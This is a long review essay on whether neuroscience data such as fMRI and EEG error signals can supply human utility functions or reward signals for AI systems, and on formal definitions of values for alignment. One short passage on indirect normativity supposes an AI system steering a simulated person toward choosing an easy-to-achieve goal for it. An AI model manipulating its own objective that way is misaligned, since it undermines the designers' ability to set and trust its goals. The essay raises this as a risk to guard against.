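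Measurement error also distorts the size of the estimated utilities. Suppose two people's true values for a set of foods both have a standard deviation of 1. One lies still in the scanner (noise σ = 1) and the other fidgets (noise σ = 2). If an analyst fits a straight line from signal to value for each person, the predicted values will have standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.45. The fidgeter will seem to care less about food, although the two differ only in how noisy their scans are.

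Other studies support the finding that the brain responds to the value of things even when a person isn't asked to judge it. In 2011 Ifat Levy and colleagues scanned people while they passively viewed consumer goods. Activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the middle of the forehead, predicted their later choices between the goods. Anita Tusche, Stefan Bode and John-Dylan Haynes (2010) scanned people while showing them pictures of cars, and distracted some of them from the pictures. After the scan, participants said which cars they would be willing to buy. Activity patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex and the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, predicted the answers of both distracted and attentive participants.

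Analysts fitted all of these models to people's choices or stated intentions, so the models have the same circularity problem as checking a value signal against choice. If people buy crisps on impulse and regret it, a model trained on those purchases will learn to detect the impulse.

### Forecasting what a crowd will do

Brain data would be more useful if they could predict something that the same people's choices couldn't. Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson reported such a case in 2017. They scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to fund real projects from a crowdfunding website, then waited several weeks to see which projects reached their funding goals.

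Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens (part of the striatum) predicted whether each participant would fund a project. Only activity in the nucleus accumbens also forecast which projects would succeed on the website, and the participants' own funding decisions did not. Genevsky and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study.

A signal that helps to predict a choice could forecast the market better than the choice itself. One explanation is that a choice combines a quick emotional response, which many people share, with considerations that vary more, such as how much money someone has. Averaging over 30 people removes personal quirks but not differences between the group as a whole and the website's visitors. If the participants were mostly short of money, for example, their choices would reflect that, while their emotional responses might not.

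This is good evidence that brain activity can contain useful information missing from the choices made at the same time. But the outcome it forecasts is an average over thousands of strangers, which is closer to a project's popular appeal than to anyone's utility function. The brain activity can't show whether a particular participant who turned a project down made a mistake, because she might have found it exciting and still had good reasons not to pay for it.

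### Brain responses as rewards for machines

Engineers have also tried using a person's brain responses as feedback for a machine she is watching. Most of this work uses EEG because fMRI is too slow and needs a scanner that weighs several tonnes. A common signal is the error-related potential, a brief change in voltage when someone notices a mistake. It occurs involuntarily, so a person can give feedback without pressing a button or interrupting the task.

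Thorsten Zander, a neurotechnology researcher, has been a leading advocate of passive brain–computer interfaces, which respond to brain activity that the user produces without trying to control anything. In 2016 he and colleagues had people watch a cursor jump around a grid that contained a target. Their EEG responses differed depending on whether the cursor jumped towards the target or away from it. A program learned from these responses which directions the person expected and steered the cursor accordingly.

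The response grew in proportion to how far a jump departed from what the observer expected, so it indicated the size of the departure as well as its presence. Many later systems discard the information about size. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), earlier work often treated error signals as on-off triggers, and many systems had to be recalibrated for each user or adjusted during use.

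The experimenters chose the target for Zander's cursor, and everyone agreed on what counted as progress. The program only had to identify which of a few directions was right, not what the person wanted in general.

### Error signals for a robot arm

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tried error signals on a harder control problem. A simulated seven-joint robot arm had to pick up an object from a cluttered table and carry it to a goal. Its ordinary reward was sparse, covering only success and collisions.

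The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot act. A neural network learned to estimate p, the probability that the observer would perceive an action as an error. Kim and colleagues describe training the network for each person on data from the other 11, so it didn't need examples from that person. They then defined the arm's reward at each step as

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p),

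where α sets how much the brain signal counts. If p is 0.2 and α is 0.3, the arm gains 0.09. If p is 0.9, it loses 0.12.

| Weight on brain signal (α) | Success rate | Path efficiency | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 | 3.40 |
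| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 | 1.86 |

At the best weight, success rose from 22% to 37%, but results varied so much within each condition that the size of the gain is uncertain. With α fixed at 0.3, learning was faster with signals from nearly all 12 people than with the task reward alone, over five runs each. This is better evidence that the signals helped. Kim and colleagues say the network detected errors only moderately accurately for some people, but they give no figures. They also don't explain how they matched stored recordings of people watching a different robot to the simulated arm's moves.

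At the highest weight, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the lowest success rate. Kim and colleagues think that a large weight amplifies noise in the brain signal and makes the arm too cautious. The formula may also contribute, because an arm that moved for 100 steps with p at 0.2 would collect 15 points at α = 0.5 without lifting anything. Unlike potential-based shaping, this bonus can change which behaviour is best.

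The researchers set the arm's goal by writing the task reward by hand, and the brain signal helped it learn faster. Without the task reward, the brain signal would train the arm to avoid movements that look clumsy, but not specifically to deliver the object.

### A driver's surprise

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from people driving in virtual reality. They recruited 32 people and analysed data from 20, after excluding those who felt motion sick or weren't engaged enough in the task. In the main scenario, participants followed another car closely while a third car tailgated them. The car in front braked hard at unpredictable moments.

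The researchers measured the P3, a rise in voltage about 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event. It was much larger when participants had to brake than in a control condition where an AI system controlled the speed and they only steered. A later peak also correlated with a slower reaction, though this was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044).

To avoid needing a person in the loop, Zhuang and colleagues trained a network to look at images of the road and predict whether the P3 would be strong or weak. They set the dividing line so that each category contained half the trials, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 82% of the time. This figure measures how well the network predicts a brain response from a picture, not how accurately the drivers' brains can be read.

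A self-driving program then learned in simulation with a penalty equal to the predicted probability of a strong P3. It also lost 100 points for a collision and 1 for standing still, and had a reward for keeping a suitable distance. These are the average driving scores over five training runs, where 100 means completing every route without a collision:

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
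|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Starting from imitation of human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Learning from people's comparisons of clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The penalty clearly helped compared with ordinary reinforcement learning in the braking scenario. Its lead over learning from comparisons is less certain because results varied between runs. The comparisons also came from only three people, who made 2,000 judgements in about ten hours. No alternative used a network trained on the same images with a label that needs no EEG, such as whether the driver braked, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the brain data and how much from warning the program about dangerous scenes.

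The control condition also shows why the P3 shouldn't be read as dislike. The car in front braked in both conditions, and participants presumably didn't want a crash in either, but the P3 was larger when they had to react. Zhuang and colleagues interpret its size as a sign of mental effort, and they cite research in which surprising events produced a similar response even when they were irrelevant to the task.

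In emergency braking, surprise and danger nearly always occur together, so penalising surprise also reduces danger. Applying the same penalty to holiday routes would require a new assumption about what people want. A passenger might be pleasantly surprised to see the sea come into view, and a car that avoided every scene likely to surprise her would take a duller road.

### Wrong goals and wrong methods

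Neural Value Alignment, a method published in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August 2026, tries to extract more from the brain's response than the fact that something went wrong. KAIST, a South Korean university, developed it with Microsoft Research Asia. Its researchers recorded people's EEG while they watched an AI system perform tasks, and found different patterns for two kinds of mismatch:

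- A reward prediction error occurs when the system pursues the wrong goal.
- A state prediction error occurs when it pursues the right goal in an unexpected way.

New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* illustrates the difference with the example of a woman asking a robot for a drink. If she wants water and the robot brings coffee, it has the wrong goal. If it fills a glass from the tap when there was a bottle beside her, it has the right goal but uses a method she didn't expect.

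A deep learning system classified the EEG as showing a state prediction error, a reward prediction error or both. After a state prediction error, the machine keeps its estimate of the goal and changes its actions. After a reward prediction error, it re-estimates the goal. In simulations, an agent with both signals adapted faster to a sudden change of goal than agents that used only one signal or only observed behaviour. The method also performed better than existing approaches when some feedback was missing.

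This addresses a weakness of inferring goals from actions, because a person who picks up a cup may intend to drink from it or hand it to someone. But the published demonstration was a simulation. As New Atlas notes, nobody has shown a robot reading a person's EEG while it moves around their house, and EEG is noisier outside the laboratory. KAIST's announcement also omits the number of participants and the classifier's accuracy, so it is hard to judge how often a real machine would respond to an error that hadn't happened.

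Suppose the robot considers a person equally likely to want water, coffee, tea or juice, and it brings coffee. The classifier detects 80% of wrong goals and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones. If it reports a wrong goal, the probability that she wanted coffee falls from 25% to 8%, and the probability of each other drink rises to 31%. This single signal is useful, but the robot would have learned more if she had named the drink she wanted.

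### What a utility function needs beyond error signals

A reward prediction error depends on what the person expected as well as on what she got. Suppose water is worth 10 to the thirsty woman and coffee is worth 4. The first time the robot brings coffee when she expects water, the error is 4 − 10 = −6. After a week of this she expects coffee, and the error is 4 − 4 = 0. Then the robot breaks down and she expects nothing. If a visitor brings her coffee, the error is 4 − 0 = +4.

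Coffee was worth 4 to her all along, but a machine that treated the error as her utility would conclude after a week that she no longer minded getting it. To recover the drink's value, the machine would need to add back what she expected, which it would have to estimate from other evidence. If her expectations settle at the average of what the robot does, even a consistently bad robot will eventually produce an average error of zero.

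Even if we could read the value of each outcome as it happened, a utility function would also need a common scale for comparing the gap between coffee and water with the gap between water and champagne. A classifier's 90% confidence that an outcome was the "wrong goal" doesn't measure how bad the outcome was for the person. Confidence may be high for a trivial mistake because the person's brain produced an unusually clear signal.

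An experimenter could calibrate the signals with gambles, as in the monkey studies, but the EEG studies described here didn't do this. They tested whether the signal improved a machine's performance, which is a much easier standard to meet, because a reward can steer a robot arm in the right direction even if the gaps between its values are wrong.

Another difficulty is that people choose among outcomes nobody has yet experienced, such as careers or changes in the law. An error signal arises only after the machine has acted, and someone who wants to know how bad a crash would be can't wait for the driver's response to one. The food and driving studies partly address this by using a model to predict for new cases, but those cases resemble the old ones. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their network works only for the type of scenario it was trained on, and a model fitted to snacks has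 no obvious way to value a year of retraining.

A model could instead predict responses to descriptions or pictures of future outcomes. This would measure how the brain responds to thinking about those outcomes. A photograph of a beach may well produce a strong response in someone who wouldn't enjoy living near one.

Finally, the measurement has to be repeatable from day to day and comparable between people. In 2020 Maxwell Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments on the reliability of brain responses to tasks in fMRI and found an average of about 0.4, where 1 would mean that differences between people were perfectly repeatable. Someone with an unusually strong response on Monday may well have an ordinary one on Friday, so a scan is a poor basis for statements such as "this person cares more about food than most". The figure applies to differences between people, and a single person's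 ranking of foods might be more stable.

EEG signals vary too, because electrodes shift and skulls differ in thickness. The robot arm results are encouraging, since a network trained on 11 people apparently helped with signals from a twelfth. But recognising that people noticed an error is easier than comparing how much two of them minded, because someone whose signal has twice the voltage of another person's isn't necessarily twice as disappointed.

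### Proposals to train large models on brain data

Maël Donoso, of the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, makes a much more ambitious proposal in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that developers should train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, partly on brain recordings. One method, "reinforcement learning from human brain", would be a counterpart to learning from human ratings. A second, "chain of thought from human brain", would use neural data to improve step-by-step reasoning.

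Donoso distinguishes between everything a person's brain does over time, B(t), her observable behaviour, A(t), and the part of her brain activity that instruments can record, B*(t). All voluntary action comes from the brain, so A(t) contains only some of the information in B(t). A rating from 1 to 5, for example, leaves out most of what went on in her brain while she was deciding. Donoso hypothesises that B*(t) contains some of this missing information, and that a model trained on B*(t) could align better with human values than one trained on ratings alone.

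The comparison between A(t) and B(t) is persuasive but doesn't settle whether brain recordings would help. That depends on whether today's recordings contain information about a person's values that her words and actions don't, and whether anyone can extract it. The crowdfunding study is the best evidence here that a scan can provide information that choices don't. The food study doesn't test this directly, because scoring a model on how well it predicts a person's choices can't show that it reflects her values more accurately than those choices do. The driving study doesn't either, because it didn't compare the predicted brain response with a similar warning signal learned without EEG.

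Donoso supports the broader idea with studies in which brain data improved image recognition and robot movement, and with systems that partly decode imagined or inner speech. Decoded speech is easier to check than decoded values, because researchers can ask someone to imagine a particular sentence and then compare the decoder's output with it. Researchers have no agreed record of a person's values to check against, and it isn't clear which of several valuations in the same brain should have authority.

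He points out that it makes little sense to use expensive scans to reconstruct text that people have already written, and he recommends saving brain data for a few high-value steps in training. He also expects that later discoveries will let researchers find new signals in existing recordings. That is plausible for fMRI data collected during well-documented tasks, but later discoveries can't recover information that the scanner never captured.

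Researchers could test his proposal for values fairly cheaply. They could record people's EEG as they read and rated pairs of chatbot answers, then train one reward model on the ratings and another on both the ratings and the EEG. A week later, they could ask the same people which answers had actually helped them. If the second model predicted these later judgments better, the EEG would have added information that the ratings lacked. If it predicted only the original ratings better, it would have learned more about how people rate answers, including their mistakes.

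## Which of the brain's valuations would count as utility

The brain computes an option's value in several ways, and the results can differ, so even a perfect brain scan wouldn't show which signal to treat as a person's utility.

### Cached and computed values

A commuter has driven to work over a bridge for years. This morning she hears that the bridge is closed. If she thinks ahead, she will take the tunnel, but she may drive to the bridge out of habit.

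Model-free valuation stores a number for each action and adjusts it after each experience. A slightly simplified version of the rule in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward that follows, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the next action. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, and α sets how fast the stored value changes. Suppose the commuter's stored values are 10 for the bridge and 6 for the tunnel, a blocked journey is worth 0, and α is 0.2. The bridge's stored value falls to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, so it takes three blocked trips before the tunnel has the higher stored value.

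Model-based valuation uses a mental map of what leads to what:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

R is the immediate reward, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. Experience changes the map. Each time an action leads to s′, the learner updates

P(s′|s, a) ← P(s′|s, a) + η[1 − P(s′|s, a)],

where η is another learning rate, and lowers the other probabilities to match. The commuter can also change her map on hearing the news, and the value of the bridge then drops to 0 before she leaves home.

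An intermediate kind of valuation uses the successor representation, which stores predictions about which states will follow, but not how good they are. A driver who relied on it would see at once that there was no point in going to work on a public holiday, but would still head for the closed bridge. Momennejad (2017) reports evidence of this pattern from two experiments with people.

### The two-step task

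Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to tell the two main kinds of valuation apart. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. In each trial, they first chose between two Tibetan characters. One character led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. On the second screen, they chose between two more options, each of which paid a pound coin or nothing. The chances of winning drifted between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

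Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose someone picks the character that usually leads to pink, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner has been rewarded for picking that character, so she becomes more likely to pick it again. A model-based learner raises her estimate of the blue screen's value. If she raises it by 0.2, the value of the other character rises by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the value of the one she picked rises by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so she becomes more likely to switch.

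| Last trial | Model-free: chance of repeating the first choice | Model-based: chance of repeating the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Rises | Rises |
| Common transition, no win | Falls | Falls |
| Rare transition, win | Rises | Falls |
| Rare transition, no win | Falls | Rises |

People's choices reflected both kinds of value. The model-free effect of winning was clear in 14 of the 17 people and the model-based pattern in 10, with 7 showing both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that took a weighted average of the two values. The median weights were 61% for the model-free value and 39% for the model-based one.

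They also scanned the participants with fMRI. Prediction errors in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, reflected both model-free values and the planner's values, though on the standard account they should have reflected only model-free values. The planner's values had more weight in people whose choices relied more on planning. A researcher who tried to infer the planner's values from this region would therefore get much the same mixture as from choices.

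Later work has questioned whether the choices were a mixture. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they report that they had replaced abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about physical causes and effects. They expected this only to reduce confusion, but all evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

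Their explanation is that someone who plans with a wrong model of the task can look like a partly model-free learner. For example, if she believes that certain characters are lucky whichever screen follows, she will deliberately repeat a character after any win. The researchers found ample evidence that participants often misunderstand the task. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original version also gave people little incentive to plan. So the 61% is weak evidence of how habitual people are in general. Other evidence supports the distinction between model-based and model-free systems, since animals with damage to the brain areas for one can still use the other.

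### Wanting, liking and remembering

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something, which is the motivation to get it, from liking it, which is the pleasure of having it. In 1989 he and colleagues destroyed most of the dopamine supply to the forebrain in rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips, a standard sign of pleasure in rats, as much as healthy rats did. An observer who saw only the untouched food would conclude that it had no value to them.

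Daniel Kahneman drew a similar distinction for people. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels as it happens. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had 32 men hold one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt. When the men had to repeat one of the trials, 22 chose the longer one, even though it added 30 seconds of pain.

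Kahneman's explanation is that people remember the worst and last moments of an experience and largely neglect how long it lasted. On this view the men made a mistake, but that assumes the badness of an experience is the sum of its moments. Someone might reasonably care how it ends.

Measuring feelings as they happen doesn't give an obvious utility scale either. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites a gambling study in which people's momentary well-being closely followed their recent prediction errors. Happiness measured this way would fade, like the EEG error signals, as outcomes became familiar.

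### A utility function inside the planner

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) suggest that people may have a "hidden" utility function in the model-based system, and that their choices look inconsistent because other systems also influence what they choose. Nielsen and Jensen treat inconsistency as random error, but Muehlhauser and Helm would use neuroscience to predict when habits override the model-based system, and by how much.

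The commuter shows what this could gain. Her planner values the tunnel at 6 and the bridge at 0, while her habits still favour the bridge by 10 to 6. If planning has a weight of 0.4, the overall difference in favour of the tunnel is

0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0,

so under softmax choice she takes each route half the time. An analyst who assumes random errors will conclude that she is indifferent. One who knows the weight and her stored values can subtract the habit and recover the planner's preference of 6 for the tunnel.

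This calculation needs her full history of rewards. An experimenter controls that history in an experiment, but nobody has it for a person's life. The calculation also assumes the two systems are separate until the moment of choice. According to *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, recent findings favour the view that they interact during learning. If the commuter's habit began with careful planning years ago, subtracting it would remove some of her deliberate judgement.

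Now suppose the radio station named the wrong bridge and hers is open. The method still removes her habit as a deviation from her plan, even though the habit picks the better route. A defender can reply that her utility function concerns getting to work quickly, which a false belief about the bridge doesn't change. That seems correct, but then her utility can't be the planner's final valuation of each route. The analyst has to separate the rewards she plans for from her beliefs about how to get them. This can go wrong even in a laboratory. If a participant in the two-step task plans with a mistaken idea of how the task works and the analyst classifies her choices as habit, the method will discard her deliberate choices as errors.

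We can't reliably find the planner's preferences by asking people for their reasons either. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One man said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had originally chosen looked solemn.

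The model-free system may also hold some of what people value. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* mentions a suggestion that this system contributes to moral judgements, especially those based on duties. A woman who keeps a promise even when she expects to profit from breaking it might not want an analyst to remove her reluctance to break promises. Muehlhauser and Helm choose the planner because they think people would endorse it on reflection. This is a normative assumption, like treating the deliberate system as the real user of a platform, and brain recordings can't confirm it. Muehlhauser and Helm present the choice as only a possible first step, after which someone would still have to work out what people would want if they knew more.

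### Where the planner's rewards come from

The look-ahead equation takes the reward R as an input. Daw and colleagues describe a model-based learner as tracking transition probabilities and immediate rewards. A person can therefore use planning to get rewards, but the equation doesn't determine which rewards are worth having. A smoker who checks which shops are open late and drives across town for cigarettes is planning well. If habits and plans draw on the same rewards, giving planning priority over habit won't help someone who finds the wrong things rewarding.

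How rewarding something is can depend on the state of the body. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes rats that normally dislike intensely salty food. After going without salt, they wanted the food even before tasting it again. If they had relied on values stored from earlier tastes, they would have avoided it.

People also invent rewards. In an experiment Gershman describes, four- and five-year-olds could reach some pencils easily but had to jump for others. Most children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but children invited to play were more willing to jump. The extra effort makes sense only given a goal that the child has just made up. Gershman proposes that people choose goals partly for the positive surprise they expect from progress, so a goal loses its appeal once they have mastered it. If so, a reward function measured today may be out of date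 next month.

### Human reward as a target for AI

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Butlin asks whether AI systems should aim at people's reward functions. He defines a reward function as an innate disposition, used in learning, to treat some things as good or bad. Food and some kinds of social contact are rewarding from the start, while people learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. A person's reward function is in this sense more fundamental than her other values. Butlin judges a target by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

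A life high in reward would probably include good food, close relationships and little physical suffering. If progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers claim, it would include knowledge and skill too. But Butlin gives three reasons for doubt:

- A person's own brain has to generate reward signals from what she perceives, so direct brain stimulation might score as highly as a good life.
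- If pleasure is the reward, a life of pleasant simulated experiences would also score highly.
- The brain's learning systems may use different reward functions, in which case a person has no single one, and the whole framework may not fit people.

Treating reward as a utility function raises a further difficulty. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes how an AI agent thinks during training but doesn't express how good an outcome is. If people are similar, a woman's reward function might explain how she came to love her friends, but she now wants her friends rather than the reward signal.

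Sotala treats a value as a learned concept that carries a positive or negative feeling because of its past association with reward, and that a person now cares about for its own sake. An AI system would first find out what rewards a person, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. It would judge its own actions in the same way, so it must not rewrite her brain to make her easier to please if she would hate the idea.

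A person's feelings can correct what an analyst would wrongly infer from some of their choices. Sotala cites a test in which a child points to one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. An analyst who looked only at what they ended up with would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

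The weak point is the choice of liking over wanting, which Sotala calls preliminary and bases on the intuition that wanting without liking resembles compulsion. He also acknowledges that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. Feelings also change with the situation, as when a familiar street seems threatening at night. Sotala takes this as evidence that feelings track value in context, but anyone building a utility function would need a rule for when to trust them, since someone afraid of flying may dread a holiday that she will later be glad she took.

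### Whether neural evidence can bear on welfare

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer extend their choice-only view to welfare. In their view, when economists say that a change makes someone better off, they mean that she would choose it. Economists use this definition to compare institutions and make no claim about her happiness.

The economist Colin Camerer, writing with George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec in 2005, used Berridge's work to challenge economists' view that satisfying people's wants is good. That view assumes that people will like what they want, an assumption that needs evidence if people can want things without liking them.

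Douglas Bernheim is more cautious. He and Antonio Rangel keep choice as the basis of welfare but allow other evidence to disqualify particular choices. Suppose a man picks crisps over an apple when a crisps advert is showing, and the apple otherwise. His choices conflict, so they don't establish which is better for him. If neural data showed that he hadn't registered the apple while the advert was on, an analyst could set aside his choice of crisps and rely on his choice of the apple.

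Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out four conditions that such an argument has to meet:

1. The neural measure must track the quantity it supposedly represents, across more than one task, and its link to that quantity must be stable or the analyst must model how it varies.
2. The analyst must rule out rival models of the decision that have different implications for welfare, or openly acknowledge them.
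3. The analyst must state and defend a standard of welfare.
4. Any use in policy must be practical and fair, including in how it classifies people.

The third condition is necessary because the standard of welfare plays no part in producing the data. In one of Zhu's models, a person acts on a mixture of long-run and short-run utility:

utility acted on = λ × long-run utility + (1 − λ) × short-run utility.

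Suppose a cigarette is worth −2 to a smoker in the long run and +6 in the short run, and her brain gives these values weights of λ and 1 − λ. When λ is 0.8, the total is −0.4 and she doesn't smoke. The sight of a packet lowers λ to 0.5, which raises the total to +2, so she smokes. A law that hides the packets spares her a loss of 2 by the long-run standard but deprives her of a gain of 6 by the short-run standard. Her choices and brain activity would be the same whichever standard we used to judge the law. Gul and Pesendorfer are right that neural data can't supply a standard, but choice data can't show that choice is the right standard either.

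Neural data could still help with the second condition. Zhu considers the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales by date of birth. In one model of adolescent smoking, cues push adolescents into smoking by mistake. In another, called rational addiction, they are pursuing a stable long-term goal. Zhu argues that both models predict the same uptake, the same response to expected price changes and the same stated wish to quit. The models differ in the prediction errors they imply in the brain, so neural recordings could in principle distinguish them, but existing studies of adolescents can't.

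The government used no neural measurements when it assessed the law. It judged the law by health outcomes and valued each additional year of life in full health at £70,000. Better brain recordings might have strengthened the case that young smokers are making a mistake, but they couldn't have shown that health was the right standard or that it is fair to give different rights to two adults born a few days apart.

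## Defining a utility function from a complete model of a brain

Suppose a scanner could record everything in a woman's brain, and a computer could run an exact model of it for as long as anyone liked. We would still need to define which feature of the model is her utility function. Several researchers have proposed definitions since 2012, mostly to give a future AI system a goal that they can state mathematically. Their definitions are variously based on what she would conclude after long reflection, how her decisions are organised, which goals her brain is good at achieving, or what she thinks about particular situations.

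### Letting a simulated person decide

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, defined utility as the answer that a simulated person would give. ("Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying how to work out a goal instead of specifying the goal itself.) The definition has three steps:

1. Use data about a person to fix a mathematical model of her brain.
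2. Put the model in a simulated environment designed for reflection, and let her think there, perhaps for centuries.
3. Treat whatever she finally outputs as the definition of utility.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts the same idea in the first person, defining the utility of a world as how good I would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection.

Nobody could run such a simulation today, but an AI system might not need to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), which criticizes the proposal, compares the definition to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). We can't count those primes, but we can estimate that one in 9 × 10^29 numbers below that limit is prime. An AI system might similarly estimate what the person would conclude without simulating her centuries of thought.

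The second step contains the normative assumption, because whoever designs the environment affects what the person concludes. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives hunger as an example. People reason worse and are less charitable when they are hungry, so a designer might leave hunger out. But someone who never feels hunger may lose some of her sympathy for people who do. The designer also has to decide how long the person should think.

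These choices would matter less if nearly everyone who reflected for long enough reached the same conclusions. The same essay considers this possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. It also warns that if she settles on a slightly wrong function, a system that maximises it could produce a very different world than a system that maximises the right one would.

Another worry is that the AI system might influence its own goal. If the simulated person thinks about the system that will use her answer, the system might act in ways that lead her to choose a goal that is easy to achieve. The designers could give the simulation no input and keep her from simulating the system. But she might decide to simulate it anyway once she understood how to do so safely.

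The simulation would first require a model of the person's brain. Neuroscientists could build one by hand, or a program could search for one that fits recordings of the person. But the search might find a program that fits the recordings without modelling her brain, and that program's output after a century of simulated thought might have nothing to do with what she would say. Christiano also came to worry that an AI system might become powerful before it could reason well about such an abstract definition. He thought the definition was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he never presented it as an adequate solution.

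### Interpreting the brain's algorithm

The philosopher June Ku objects that a simulation of the whole person includes her biases. After centuries in a strange environment, she might be wiser, but she might also be stuck in her moral blind spots, or have become someone else. Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, tries to isolate the part of her thinking that corrects her values. It consists of code in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. The main function takes a causal model of the world and causal models of the adult human brains in it, and returns a utility function for an AI system. It works in four stages:

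1. For each brain, find a decision algorithm, with beliefs and preferences, whose structure matches the brain's causal processes. Among the candidates, prefer those that compress the brain's behaviour well and are charitable, which means that they make the person's thinking coherent and her actions sensible given her beliefs.
2. Work out what the beliefs and preferences are about. The simplest states refer only to the person's own sensations, and she refers to outside things through combinations such as "the cause of this sensation".
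3. Simulate many ways in which the person might develop. Give more weight to those that better satisfy her own standards for deciding what to value, and less to those where her values change for unrelated reasons.
4. Combine the resulting values of different people.

Charity is a normative assumption because it rules out interpreting the woman who always eats cake as hating cake and being perfectly irrational. The third stage adds the normative assumption that a person's standards for choosing her values have authority over those values. If she wants a cigarette but thinks she should drop any desire she would be ashamed to explain, and she would be ashamed to explain this one, her standard counts against it.

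Critics asked how the code could tell a distortion from a legitimate part of someone's character, since the same tendency may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answers that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. This definition avoids a fixed list of biases, but it depends on the first stage identifying those standards correctly.

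Ku first tried to extract the standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The third stage therefore simulates whole people too, which brings back some of the risk that Ku sees in Christiano's proposal. The penalty for unrelated changes is meant to limit this risk.

Ku says that the only uncomputable part of the code is Kolmogorov complexity, and that a finite approximation could replace it. The rest is computable in principle but would take impractically long to run, which makes the code hard to check. At one point about 42% of its procedures had an automated test, mostly the simpler ones. These tests can catch programming errors, but they can't show that the whole program would find a real person's values.

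Readers can still find mistakes by inspection. One asked how the AI system would choose between the median outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. The code didn't determine this choice because it only ranked outcomes, and ordinal utilities can't settle choices between gambles. Ku agreed that the rankings would have to cover lotteries. This gap would have been easy to miss in ordinary English, so trying to write everything as code had some value even though nobody could run it.

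### Bayes' theorem for physical objects

Ku's code begins with a set of brains, whereas Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, asks what an arbitrary physical object wants. The setting is a cellular automaton, a simple model universe made of cells that change state by fixed rules. Those rules don't include people or preferences, so a definition has to find both in patterns of cells.

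For an object x and a possible utility function u, Bayes' theorem gives

P(u | x) = P(x | u) × P(u) / P(x).

P(u) is the prior plausibility of the utility function. Oesterheld suggests making it higher for functions with shorter descriptions. P(x | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise u would have chosen x. This probability is therefore higher for objects that increase u more than most alternatives would. Entropy increases almost everywhere, so the fact that a rock increases it is only weak evidence that entropy is the rock's utility function.

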